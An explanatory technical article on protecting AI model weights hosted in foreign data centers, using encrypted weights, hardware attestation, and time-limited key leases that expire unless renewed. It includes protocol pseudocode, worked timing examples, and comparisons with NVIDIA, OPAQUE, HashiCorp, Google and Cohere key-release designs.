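# Time-limited key leases and periodic re-attestation for AI model weights hosted abroad

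## Encrypted weights, attestation and the limits of a one-time key release

A key lease is a proposed safeguard for AI models that run in data centers their developers do not control. The developer stores the model in encrypted form and sends the decryption key only to hardware that can show what software it is running. Permission to use the key expires after a set time unless the developer renews it. The lease adds this time limit to encryption and hardware checks that are already commercial products.

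The developer needs to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Anyone who gets a readable copy can run or retrain the model without the developer's consent, and nothing the developer does afterwards will affect that copy.

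### Why weights go abroad

Most of the reasons for hosting weights abroad are commercial. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) cites the years that a grid connection can take in parts of the United States, local moratoriums on new sites, and foreign governments that offer plentiful energy, quick permits and subsidies. Location also matters more for inference, the work of answering users' queries, than for training, because a distant data center delays every answer. A developer that wants fast service in a region therefore has a reason to keep a copy of its weights there. Another reason is that customers with sensitive records want to process them on machines they control, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to a design for such deployments.

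A prominent example is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI, in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, called the first international deployment of its infrastructure programme. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), described a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the wider campus project. He is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so a dispute with the operator would be hard to distinguish from a dispute with the state.

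On 14 July 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to the UAE, and Emirati companies can now host frontier models without the security conditions that came with earlier shipments. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) warned that weights there may become harder to protect because Washington now has less visibility and less legal authority. Protecting the weights therefore depends more on the safeguards the developer builds into the deployment.

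Brookings names several dangers of foreign sites. Spies or insiders may steal the weights. The host state may have the legal power to make a company hand over data or change its operations, and it gains leverage over a developer that cannot easily move. The buildings are also targets. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a possible next target.

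A missile strike and a seizure call for different defenses, though. A strike that destroys the servers ends the developer's service from them, but it also destroys that copy of the weights. Key leases are meant for when the servers survive, still powered on, but are controlled by someone the developer no longer trusts.

### Decrypting weights on someone else's machine

Encrypting the stored weights is easier than protecting them during use. To answer a query, the hardware has to multiply the user's input by the actual weight values, so the weights must be readable somewhere in the foreign building. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that they were not mature enough for inference at this scale.

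Their paper frames the problem as trust among three parties. The model owner wants to hide the weights from everyone else. The data owner (the customer or end user) wants to hide the prompts and answers. The service provider runs the machines and wants to assure the other two that it can see neither the weights nor the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that none of the three trusts the others, and that an attacker may control every computer and network link outside one small protected area.

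That protected area is the *enclave*, a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the host's operators are not supposed to be able to read. For large models, it is usually a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete virtual computer with GPUs attached. The processor shields this machine's memory even from the host's operating system. Using such environments is called confidential computing, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda, ranks fourth in importance.

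A developer in another country cannot see whether a machine is a real enclave or an ordinary server posing as one. *Attestation* addresses this problem by having the hardware provide signed evidence of the software and firmware an enclave is running. The evidence contains *measurements*, which are cryptographic hashes, or short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the software they describe. The chip signs them with its own private key, and the manufacturer certifies that key. Microsoft compares one version of the process to a passport check, in which an attestation service first examines the enclave's evidence and a secrets manager then acts as the border officer.

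A host might record an attestation from an intact enclave and send it again later from a tampered machine. To prevent this, the checking service first sends a *nonce*, a random value used only once, and accepts only attestations that include it.

A successful check releases the *weight key*, which decrypts the stored weights. A *key service* holds that key and controls who receives it, so the risk to the weights depends partly on where this service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it most convenient to use the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model, but that company, or an intruder in the developer's account there, could then rewrite the access policy and decrypt everything. Running the service on the developer's own machine, possibly at another site, removes this risk but requires an external network connection and some difficult engineering. The key service can also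 run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as effectively requiring this last arrangement for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

RAND's preference fits poorly with a lease, because a key that stays entirely inside a foreign enclave is well hidden but leaves the developer at home with nothing to withhold. A lease needs a *home key service*, which the developer controls from outside the host country.

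### A one-time release, step by step

NVIDIA publishes a detailed version of the whole arrangement, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026. It is a reference architecture, a worked design for other companies to build from. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the sequence:

1. The model provider builds and signs the software image that will run in the enclave, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy stating which measurements qualify for the key. It loads its keys and this policy into a key management system on the customer's premises.
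2. The platform operator, who runs the physical machines, sets up the firmware, switches the GPUs into confidential mode and launches the provider's image.
3. A verifier issues a fresh nonce. Software inside the enclave collects evidence from the CPU and the GPUs, along with measurements of the image, all bound to that nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with its list of approved values. Stale evidence, unexpected firmware or a GPU in the wrong mode means refusal.
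5. The key service confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the weight key into the enclave over a secure channel.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to accept queries.

The host's network carries all this traffic, so the weight key must be encrypted in transit. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version of the exchange, the enclave generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation. The key service encrypts the weight key with that public key, and only the enclave holds the private key needed to decrypt it.

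According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a change to the kernel, a driver or the inference server alters the measurements, and the key service withholds production keys until someone reviews and approves the new values. The operator can run the service but, in the words of NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, cannot "read the model or inference payloads."

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example) and a compromised administrator of the key service. These exclusions matter more when the weights are hosted abroad than when they are in a friendly customer's server room. The paper also acknowledges that the operator can cut the power or block the network at any time.

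The first step in the list is worth reconsidering for the same reason. An on-premises key management system suits a bank running a licensed model in its own building, where the main worry is a curious employee. If the worry is the host government, the keys are at the same site as the machines that use them, and the government could seize both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone other than the model owner controls the key service, and only software policies guard it, that party is technically able to decrypt the weights. Even if nobody breaks into a seized key service, it would keep releasing keys to any enclave that passes the policy unless the developer could still send it an order to stop.

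The design does not strictly require this placement. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version built with the security company Fortanix, which offers key management both remotely and on site. In that version, the model provider controls the key policy. A developer could adapt the design to keep the key service in its home country. This would determine who releases the key, but it would not give the developer control over a key already released.

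### After the key arrives

Every check in the sequence comes before the enclave receives the weight key. For problems that arise later, NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* defines an "emergency disablement" measure that stops key release "for approved or suspect workloads." An enclave that is already serving has already received the key, and stopping release does not remove it.

One of the tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* supports this narrow reading. The model provider disables a key, and the expected result is that decryption fails "during boot or startup" and that the service does not run "with stale access." Testers must keep a refusal from the key service and a startup error as evidence. An enclave that started last week would produce neither, so the test appears to cover only startup, although "stale access" alone might suggest that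 a running service stops too. NVIDIA's guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers, includes the same test in its own *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. Both guides also expect a workload to "fail closed" if the key service goes down, which reads most naturally as a rule for an enclave that is requesting a key at the time.

NVIDIA's operating instructions, *Operations and Failure Handling*, would be the natural place to require a running enclave to renew. They cover health metrics, logging and emergency access for operators, but do not require a workload to attest again once it has its key. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for fresh evidence and a nonce before the key is released, but does not require this check to be repeated later.

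The closest thing to a renewal is a "heartbeat." In the Fortanix version, operators monitor attestation heartbeats, along with certificate failures and startup logs, but NVIDIA does not say that a missed heartbeat causes an application to lose its key. Fortanix describes heartbeats as optional, saying that an application enclave "can also choose" to send them. The certificates that Fortanix issues to applications at startup last 90 days, according to Fortanix's *What is the structure of Cert Chain?*, but they identify the enclave to other machines, and their expiry does not remove a weight key from memory.

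So an enclave that holds the key can keep running the model without the key service. This makes it possible to keep the service offline and connect it only when an enclave has to decrypt the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for especially risky models. Doing so is sensible protection against unauthorized requests for the key.

Suppose a host government takes over a site and the developer disables key release within a minute. If the order gets through, no new enclave can obtain the weight key, and any enclave that reboots loses the model. Enclaves that are already running continue to answer queries, even if the cable to the developer's country is cut. The government still cannot read the weights with ordinary administrative tools, but it can use the model if it also controls the gateway that admits users. It has every reason to keep the power on, and as long as it does, it can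 try physical attacks on the hardware that holds the decrypted weights.

The Weight Custody Manifest, a newer open format from the company OPAQUE, attaches release conditions to a model's weights and is meant to keep authorization current after the first key release. However, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the format's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips.

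Under a key lease, the enclave's permission to hold the weight key would expire at a stated time. To keep serving after that, the enclave would have to send fresh attestation to the home key service and get a renewal. Without a renewal, it would have to stop serving and wipe its secrets.

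## How a lease is granted, renewed and ended

Leases began as a way to keep shared files consistent. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied networks in which many workstations read their files from one server. Each workstation kept copies of the files it used so that it did not have to contact the server for every read. Before anyone could change a file, the server needed every workstation to give up its old copy. This failed when a workstation crashed or lost its connection, because the server could not tell whether the machine had stopped running or was still using the old copy.

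Gray and Cheriton solved this by putting a time limit on every copy. They define a lease as a contract that "gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period ..." In their example, a workstation fetches the typesetting program LaTeX with a ten-second lease. If the user runs LaTeX again five seconds later, the workstation uses its copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server before using the copy. Anyone installing a new version needs the approval of every workstation that holds a lease. If a workstation does not answer, the server waits for its lease to run out and then makes the change.

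When the server cannot deliver a message, it waits instead. Gray and Cheriton valued the method because it lets a system "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication." A developer that has lost its connection to its enclaves needs to draw the same kind of conclusion. According to *Leases*, a later review on emptysqua.re, timed leases in distributed systems seem to have started with Gray and Cheriton's paper. But the paper mentions similar earlier methods, such as a directory service whose clients discarded entries at a time the server had set.

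They also described a way to withdraw a lease without contacting every workstation, at least one of which would probably be unreachable. Every workstation uses the standard commands and libraries, which rarely change, so the server can regularly broadcast a lease extension that covers all these files. To change one of them, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the existing leases to run out. Revoking a weight key works in much the same way.

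The comparison does not extend to hosts that cannot be trusted, however. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee holds despite lost messages, crashes and cut networks, but it does not cover components that misbehave rather than stop. They count faulty clocks among these, because a workstation with a slow clock could keep using a lease after it had expired on the server. This was a rare accident in a 1989 office, but someone might slow the clock deliberately on a hostile host, so the enclave needs a clock that the host cannot slow down. The enclave also has to erase an expired weight key, whereas a workstation could safely keep an out-of-date file on its disk.

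### The exchange, message by message

A lease for weights can use the same exchange as a one-time key release. The *lease length*, L, is the time from a renewal until the lease expires if no further renewal succeeds. The enclave tries to renew the lease every h minutes, where h is shorter than L, and each attempt is called a *heartbeat*.

Before deployment, the developer loads the home key service with the weight key, the approved measurements and a list of any sites or enclaves it has revoked. It also builds the service's public signing key into the enclave's software image, so that the enclave can recognize a genuine grant. A host that swaps in its own signing key changes the image's measurement, and the home service will then refuse to release the weight key. The exchange runs as follows:

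1. The enclave sends a request to the home key service and notes the reading on its own timer.
2. The service generates a nonce, records the time, and sends the nonce back as a challenge.
3. The enclave creates a temporary transport key pair. It obtains an attestation that covers both the nonce and the public transport key, and sends this evidence to the service.
4. The service checks the evidence against its policy and its revocation list.
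5. If everything matches, the service signs a grant that expires L after the time of the challenge. The first grant also contains the weight key, encrypted with the public transport key.
6. At each heartbeat the enclave goes through the same steps again. A renewal only has to carry a new expiry time, because the enclave already holds the weight key.
7. If the developer has revoked the enclave or withdrawn approval of its software, the service sends a signed refusal. The enclave stops serving and wipes its secrets at once.
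8. If the expiry time arrives and no new grant has come, the lease lapses. The enclave does the same as after a refusal.

Step 3 has to tie the nonce and the transport key together inside the signed attestation. Otherwise the host could take valid evidence from a real enclave, attach a public key of its own, and receive a weight key that it could decrypt. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) shows one way to do this, in a system that protects a small add-on to a model instead of the full weights. Intel's attestation reports include a 64-byte field that the software can fill. The system fills it with a hash, which in slightly simplified notation is

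$$d = \text{SHA-512}(p,\ n,\ K,\ s,\ r,\ w,\ H)$$

Here p is the protocol version, n the nonce, K the public key of the encrypted connection, s the session identifier, r the role of the party requesting the evidence, w the workload identifier, and H a hash of the log of what the machine loaded. SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes, so the single field commits the enclave to all seven values. If any of them changed, the hash would no longer match the signed report.

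The add-on's owner releases its key only if the report is cryptographically valid, the platform and the application both satisfy the owner's policy, and the hash matches. The owner then signs d together with the purpose of the approval. A lease could use that purpose field to separate first grants from renewals, so that nobody can pass off an approval for one as the other.

A developer can also divide the policy check in step 4 between two systems. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a key broker that compares the attestation with its reference values and then requests the key from a separate key management system, which applies its own policy. If the developer kept its revocation list in the key management system, a mistake in the broker's list of approved software would not undo a revocation.

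In pseudocode, the home key service does this:

```
on request:
    n = new random nonce
    issued[n] = now
    send challenge (n)

on evidence (n, pub, report):
    if n is unknown or already used: ignore
    mark n as used
    if report is not genuine, or does not contain hash(n, pub): ignore
    e = enclave identified in report
    if e is revoked, or its measurements are not approved:
        send signed refusal (n, pub)
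    else:
        expiry[e] = issued[n] + L
        send signed grant (n, pub, expiry[e])
            plus the weight key encrypted to pub, if this is a first grant
```

The enclave's side is about as long:

```
at startup, and then every h minutes:
    start = timer
    send request, and wait for challenge (n)
    create transport key pair (pub, priv)
    send evidence (n, pub, report containing hash(n, pub))

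on signed grant for this n and pub:
    if timer >= start + L: ignore
    if the grant carries the weight key: decrypt it and load the weights
    deadline = start + L

on signed refusal for this n and pub:
    stop serving and wipe

at all times while holding the weight key:
    if timer >= deadline: stop serving and wipe
```

The grant specifies both the transport key and the nonce. If it specified only the nonce, a host with one revoked enclave and one valid enclave could pass the revoked enclave's challenge to the valid one, then return the resulting grant to the revoked one.

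### Counting from the challenge

The home service sets the expiry time from the moment it issued the challenge. The host carries every message and can hold any of them back, so it could postpone the expiry if the lease ran from the moment the enclave received the grant.

Starting each lease when the service issues its challenge, rather than when the grant arrives, limits how long a host can keep a model running by holding back grants and delivering them later. Suppose an enclave obtains a six-hour lease at noon and sends a heartbeat every 15 minutes. The host lets each request through but holds back the grants, and by 17:45 it has 23 of them. At 18:00 the developer learns of a seizure and revokes the site. If each lease began when its grant arrived, the host could deliver the first grant just before 18:00, the second just before midnight, and so on, keeping the model running for more than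 five and a half days after the revocation. If each lease begins at its challenge, the last grant expires at 23:45 however late the host delivers it, because the service issued the last challenge at 17:45.

The rule also limits how old the evidence can get. The enclave cannot produce its attestation before the nonce exists, so the evidence is never older than the challenge. A host that holds the evidence for three hours before forwarding it receives a grant with only three hours left.

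The enclave cannot detect when the service issues the challenge. If the enclave started its timer when the challenge arrived, a host could hold the challenge for an hour and gain an extra hour of service. The pseudocode therefore starts the timer when the enclave sends its request, which must come before the challenge. The enclave's deadline then falls slightly before the expiry time recorded by the service, and any delay shortens the enclave's lease.

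Gray and Cheriton built in the same caution. In their model, a lease that lasts for a time t_s at the server is good for a shorter time t_c at the workstation:

$$t_c = \max\bigl(0,\ t_s - (m_{prop} + 2m_{proc}) - \epsilon\bigr)$$

The subtracted terms are a message's travel time (m_prop), the time to process it at both ends (2m_proc) and an allowance for disagreement between the clocks (ε). Message delays mattered when leases lasted a few seconds, but on an ordinary link they barely affect a lease of several hours. The clock allowance may matter much more if the host can interfere with the enclave's timer.

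### Why an order to stop is not enough

A developer could send an enclave a message to stop instead of setting an expiry time. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that works this way. The owner of a model add-on sends a signed revocation request. The enclave verifies the signature, runs a cleanup routine and produces a final attestation containing a revocation marker. The cleanup routine is part of the measured software, so the owner can confirm in advance that the enclave has one.

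The final attestation gives the developer evidence that the cleanup ran. If the lease lapses while the network connection is cut, the developer receives no attestation and has to infer that the enclave stopped from what it knows about the software and the clock.

A revocation request works only if it reaches the enclave, and a host that has turned against the developer can drop it. NVIDIA acknowledges that the platform operator can block the network. Encryption and signatures stop the host from reading or forging the request, but they don't make the host deliver it. Inside the enclave, a blocked revocation is indistinguishable from one that was never sent.

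File servers had a milder form of this problem. A later version of the Andrew file system relied on the server to notify workstations when a file changed, which Gray and Cheriton describe as effectively an infinite lease. If the server could not reach a workstation, it let the change go ahead, and the workstation could keep using the old copy until it next tried to contact the server. Workstations polled the server every ten minutes to limit how long this could last. Polling works if the workstation is honest and the network eventually recovers. An enclave on a hostile host may never reach the server again, so a failed poll needs a consequence.

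A lease reverses the default by requiring the enclave to receive approval from home to keep running, so its permission expires if the host blocks all messages. The signed refusal in step 7 is still useful because, if the host lets it through, the enclave stops within one heartbeat. The enclave should ignore unsigned error messages, because otherwise anyone able to inject traffic into the link could trigger a wipe.

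The home service can also work out when it is safe to treat a site as shut down. It has recorded the latest expiry time for every enclave, so after a revocation it waits for the last of those times to pass, plus a margin for clock error. If it crashes and loses its records, it can wait for the full lease length, counted from the last moment it might have issued a challenge. Gray and Cheriton's file server recovered in much the same way. It had to store only the length of the longest lease it had granted, and after a restart it delayed all changes for that long.

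### A six-hour lease and a cut cable

With a lease length of 6 hours and a heartbeat every 15 minutes, a cut link plays out like this if the last successful renewal was at time zero:

| Time since last renewal | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | A renewal succeeds and moves expiry to 6:00 |
| Between 0:00 and 0:15 | The link fails |
| 0:15 | First failed heartbeat |
| 5:45 | Twenty-third failed heartbeat |
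| 6:00 | The lease lapses, and the enclave stops serving and wipes its secrets |

If the link fails immediately after the renewal, the enclave serves for another 6 hours. If it fails just before the next heartbeat, 5 hours and 45 minutes remain. In general a cut leaves between L − h and L of service, and when h divides evenly into L, the enclave makes L/h − 1 failed attempts before expiry. (These figures ignore the fraction of a second that each exchange takes.)

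"Service" here means the enclave can run the model. Users whose queries travel over the broken link lose access straight away, while users inside the host country may notice nothing until the lease lapses.

An accidental cut is equally likely at any point between two heartbeats, so the lease has about 5 hours and 52 minutes left on average. A hostile host can get the full 6 hours by cutting the link right after a renewal, because it can see the heartbeat traffic even though it cannot read it. The developer should therefore treat 6 hours as the *exposure window*, the time for which a seized or disconnected enclave can keep running.

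In the worst case, this window depends only on L, so more frequent heartbeats do not shorten it. They do give an unreliable connection more chances to succeed, and they bring a refusal sooner if the host lets it through. An hourly heartbeat with the same lease would leave 5 to 6 hours of service and only 5 failed attempts. Choosing L means weighing the worst-case exposure against the risk of shutting down an honest site during a long outage.

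A fixed retry schedule can let the lease lapse even after the link is repaired. If engineers restore the link at 5:50, the enclave's twenty-third attempt has just failed, and its next one coincides with expiry at 6:00. The enclave could avoid the lapse, with almost no extra work, by retrying every minute or so near the deadline. One successful exchange at 5:51 would move expiry to 11:51. After a lapse, the enclave has to request a new first grant and load the weights again.

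### Expiring tokens and expiring keys

An expiring weight key is less routine than it may sound, because most of the expiring credentials that security products issue are *access tokens*. A token is a signed statement that its holder may use some service. The service checks the token each time the holder presents it, and refuses access after the expiry time. Keeping a copy of the token does not help, because the check happens on a machine that the holder does not control.

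A decryption key will decrypt the weights equally well in six hours or in six years, so a lease depends on attested software inside the enclave that the developer has reviewed and expects to obey the deadline. At the deadline, this software has to stop the service and erase both the key and the decrypted weights. If someone has already copied the key out of the enclave, the copy will still work after the lease lapses.

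In *ACLE-MCP*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a token-like lease to govern AI agents that call tools on other companies' servers. Ordinary authorization establishes that an agent may use a server, but the operator might later replace the server's software. A verifier therefore checks the software, and an issuer grants a short lease for a particular operation. A gate in front of the tool inspects the lease immediately before the tool runs.

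Ding and colleagues compared their design with four weaker ones, including one that attests the server only when the agent connects. In one set of tests, they ran four harmless tasks and six kinds of attack ten times each under all five designs, for 500 observations. Across their experiments, attestation only at connection time left some later attacks open, while the full design blocked every kind of attack they tried and allowed all the harmless tasks. In a local simulation, the 95th-percentile delay for permitted calls was about 26% higher than under ordinary authorization alone. The main experiments also simulated the attestation, so they support the logic of repeated checks but provide little evidence about real hardware.

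The gate is harder to apply to weights. Ding and colleagues assume that the gate is trustworthy and that no request can bypass it. In their design, the server's operator or its platform controls the gate. When weights are abroad, the developer does not trust the operator, so the gate has to run inside the enclave, next to the key it is supposed to take away.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), released in September 2026, comes closest to a published standard for key leases. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer." The release consists of a preliminary specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite.

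In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026), Siddique explained that the *builder*, who made the model, and the *custodian*, who runs the key-release service, both sign the manifest's release policy. The policy lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence a machine must supply. The key-release service also keeps its own record of the trusted manifest and releases no key to a machine that presents a different one, even if its signatures are valid.

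The first release follows the exchange described above, with GPU evidence where the policy requires it. After that, the format requires the protected workload to renew "within the configured cadence." If its authorization lapses, the workload must stop serving and wipe the key it holds. The cadence is configurable, so one deployment could use ten-minute leases and another ten-day leases, and both would follow the format.

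The joint signature gives the builder a say over the policy, but the custodian runs the service that enforces it. Like any key service, this one has to be out of the host's reach, so for weights held abroad the developer would have to act as custodian or appoint one outside the host country.

Most of the public evidence for the format concerns its logic. When Siddique ran the demonstration with version 0.28.2 of the kit, the service released a placeholder key to a workload with the approved measurement and refused a workload whose measurement was missing from the manifest. Pogorelec notes that the service and the workload ran in the same ordinary Python process.

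The test suite has 91 cases, which Pogorelec splits by level into 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, custody while the model is running, and the tracking of models derived from the original. All 91 passed, but they use synthetic certificates instead of chip manufacturers' certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification. The missing GPU checks are a serious gap for large models, because the decrypted weights spend most of their time in GPU memory.

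OPAQUE has also used real hardware. It told Pogorelec that it had run the key-release exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also said that two independent builds of the software kit had produced identical output across 5,948 files, which makes it easier for an outsider to confirm that the published source code matches the software in use. The exchange Pogorelec describes ends when the service seals the key to the workload, so a hardware test of a lease would have to continue past that point, block the renewals and check what remained in memory after the deadline.

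Siddique acknowledges that the people who deploy the format must still connect the renewal rule to the loop that answers queries and find a suitable source of time. He also warns that a key the Python program marks as wiped may still be in the machine's memory.

### Other key-release products

Most other systems that release keys to enclaves do so once. Several renew something afterwards, but usually not the permission to hold a decryption key.

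| System | What it renews or replaces | Effect on a weight key already in the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| NIST draft design with Intel's key broker | Nothing in the release sequence | None |
| Trustee (Confidential Containers) | Attestation tokens | None |
| Azure Secure Key Release | Nothing after release | None |
| Google Confidential Space | Attestation tokens | None |
| HashiCorp Vault | Leases on passwords and other credentials | None |
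| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Keys that protect customers' requests | None |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Permission to hold the weight key | The enclave has to stop and wipe it |

The NIST draft by Bartock and colleagues describes a typical check at key release. Its sequence resembles NVIDIA's, and the last step ends with the words "The model is now ready for use." Microsoft's Azure Secure Key Release works similarly. It compares an attestation token with a key's policy and, if they match, exports the key to the enclave.

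Trustee is the key-release software of Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs containerized applications inside enclaves. Its attestation tokens expire, but an expired token only stops the workload from fetching more secrets. The design in NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* adds a difficulty for hosting abroad, because the supplier of the confidential-computing software and the platform operator control Trustee's configuration, which can affect whether a workload gets its key. The design also cleans up temporary readable files when the workload shuts down, so a host could keep those files in memory by leaving the workload running.

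Google Confidential Space gives workloads short-lived attestation tokens, which they can exchange for access to Google's key management service. Developers commonly encrypt a large file, such as model weights, with one key and encrypt that key with a second one, which never leaves the service. When the token expires, the workload can no longer use the service to decrypt anything, but it can still decrypt the weights with the first key, which remains in its memory.

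HashiCorp Vault, a widely used store for passwords and keys, has a feature called leases that largely works as the name suggests. Vault can create a temporary database account for an application and attach a lease to it. If the application does not renew the lease, Vault instructs the database to delete the account. The password then stops working because the database rejects it, even if the application still has a copy. A weight key has no equivalent of the database, so Vault could stop handing out the key but could not remove it from the enclave.

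Cohere's Model Vault, a service that gives each customer dedicated machines, protects the customer rather than the model developer. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that Cohere had added confidential computing to the service to hide the customer's data from Cohere and from the cloud provider. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, each confidential virtual machine generates its own keys for customers' requests when it starts and replaces them periodically, and these keys never reach Cohere. A model developer needs nearly the opposite arrangement, in which someone outside the enclave can withhold permission.

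In Cohere's design, a virtual machine shares its request keys with other machines that have passed attestation, so that any of them can decrypt a customer's query and the service can grow without interruption. If enclaves in a leased deployment shared the weight key in the same way, a new machine could get it from another machine during an outage, without contacting the home key service, and start a new six-hour timer. A seized site could repeat this to keep the model running indefinitely. To prevent this, the enclave software would have to either withhold the weight key from other machines or pass on the remaining time with it, so that the new machine's lease ended no later than the old one's.

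## What a successful renewal proves

Most of the evidence in a heartbeat describes how the enclave started, so it is usually unchanged since the previous heartbeat. The developer's view of which firmware, chips and enclaves are still acceptable changes more often.

### The evidence in a heartbeat

On an Intel server, the CPU's report is a signed *quote* from TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the quote's main fields. The launch measurement is a hash of the virtual machine's initial state. Four runtime registers can record software that loads later, and version numbers identify the platform's firmware. An Intel enclave on the same server signs the quote, and a chain of certificates links the enclave's signing key to Intel.

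The GPU produces its own report. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for recent NVIDIA chips. Software in the enclave sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU signs a report containing it with a key generated at boot. The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware and compares them with the measurements in the report.

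A host might try to combine a valid CPU report with a report from a GPU in another machine. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* by binding the GPU report into the CPU quote, so that one signature covers both. Their production system, Targon, rents out anonymous owners' computers and repeats this combined attestation about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce each time.

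| Part of the evidence | What can change between two renewals |
|---|---|
| CPU launch measurement | Nothing while the enclave runs |
| CPU runtime registers | New entries, if the enclave records what it loads |
| GPU report | The GPU's mode or firmware, usually after a reset |
| Firmware versions | Usually the developer's list of acceptable versions, not the firmware |
| Certificates | Intel or NVIDIA may revoke one at any time |
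| Nonce and transport key | Both are new at every heartbeat |

Suppose Intel announces a firmware flaw on Tuesday. An enclave's evidence will look the same on Wednesday as it did on Monday, but the developer can remove the flawed version from its approved list so that the enclave's next heartbeat is refused.

Every enclave that starts from the same image also has the same launch measurement. Intel's quote contains an identifier for the processor, but one processor can run several enclaves. An enclave could show that it is the same one renewing by generating an identity key at startup, keeping the private half in protected memory and binding the public half into every report. The home key service could then keep a separate expiry record for each enclave and revoke one without affecting the others.

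Patidar and colleagues instead tie each virtual machine to the internet address it used for its first attestation. If the address changes, the machine becomes permanently inaccessible. This would be a poor choice for a leased deployment. An honest operator who switched to a satellite link after a cable cut could lose the site's enclaves, while someone who seized the building and left the network alone would keep the old address.

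### Software compromised after boot

The measurement covers "the software loaded at launch" (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026), so an attacker who breaks into the enclave an hour later does not change the measurement. The next renewal still shows that an enclave launched with the approved image is running on accepted hardware, but the attacker may now control that enclave.

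Schambach and colleagues note that in a typical Kubernetes deployment, an administrator can open a command shell with full privileges inside a running confidential virtual machine, without exploiting a software flaw. EnclaveX addresses this by adding a module to the enclave's operating system that measures each application. It releases secrets only to approved applications and disables the functions that would let an administrator copy their memory.

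Intel's runtime registers offer a more general way to record what happens after launch. Software can add to a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. When a program loads, the enclave computes the program's hash d and updates the register from r to

$$r' = H(r \,\|\, d)$$

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The enclave also keeps a log of the programs it loaded. At the next heartbeat, the verifier recomputes the register from this log, and the result will differ if anyone has deleted or reordered an entry. An attacker who starts a new program therefore leaves a permanent trace, provided that the enclave measures the program before running it.

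However, a malformed query could exploit a bug in the inference server and take over a process that is already running. The attacker may then not need to start a new program, so the register would not change. The enclave's operating system records new programs in the register, so an attacker who controls the operating system can leave out any that start later.

Runtime measurement takes little time. Schambach and colleagues found that attesting an application took about 0.015 seconds on average, though their test application did nothing except exit. Maintaining the list of approved programs is harder. Every software update changes some hashes, and if the developer forgets to approve one, the home key service will reject an enclave that hasn't been tampered with, which then wipes its weights. The choice of hardware also matters, because AMD's equivalent of TDX had no comparable runtime registers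 when Rezabek and colleagues wrote in 2025.

A developer could also restart enclaves on a schedule. This would remove an attacker whose code exists only in memory, but the developer would have to reload the weights each time, and the attacker could return through the same flaw. Some deployments need restarts anyway. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that when several of its Hopper GPUs share one confidential virtual machine, relaunching that machine is the only way to replace the keys that encrypt traffic between the CPU and GPUs.

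### Who controls the building

Attestation covers hardware and software, and neither changes when soldiers take over a data center. If they leave the power and the network connection on, the enclaves keep sending valid evidence and the home key service keeps renewing their leases. (If someone extracts a chip's attestation key, even a valid signature no longer proves that an enclave exists.)

Standard attestations identify the code that is running but not where it runs, so an operator could secretly move a workload to a machine that is easier to attack. Rezabek and colleagues try to solve part of this problem by linking the enclave's report to a second security chip on the same server, for which the cloud provider has issued a certificate. A remote verifier can then confirm that the enclave is running on one of the provider's machines.

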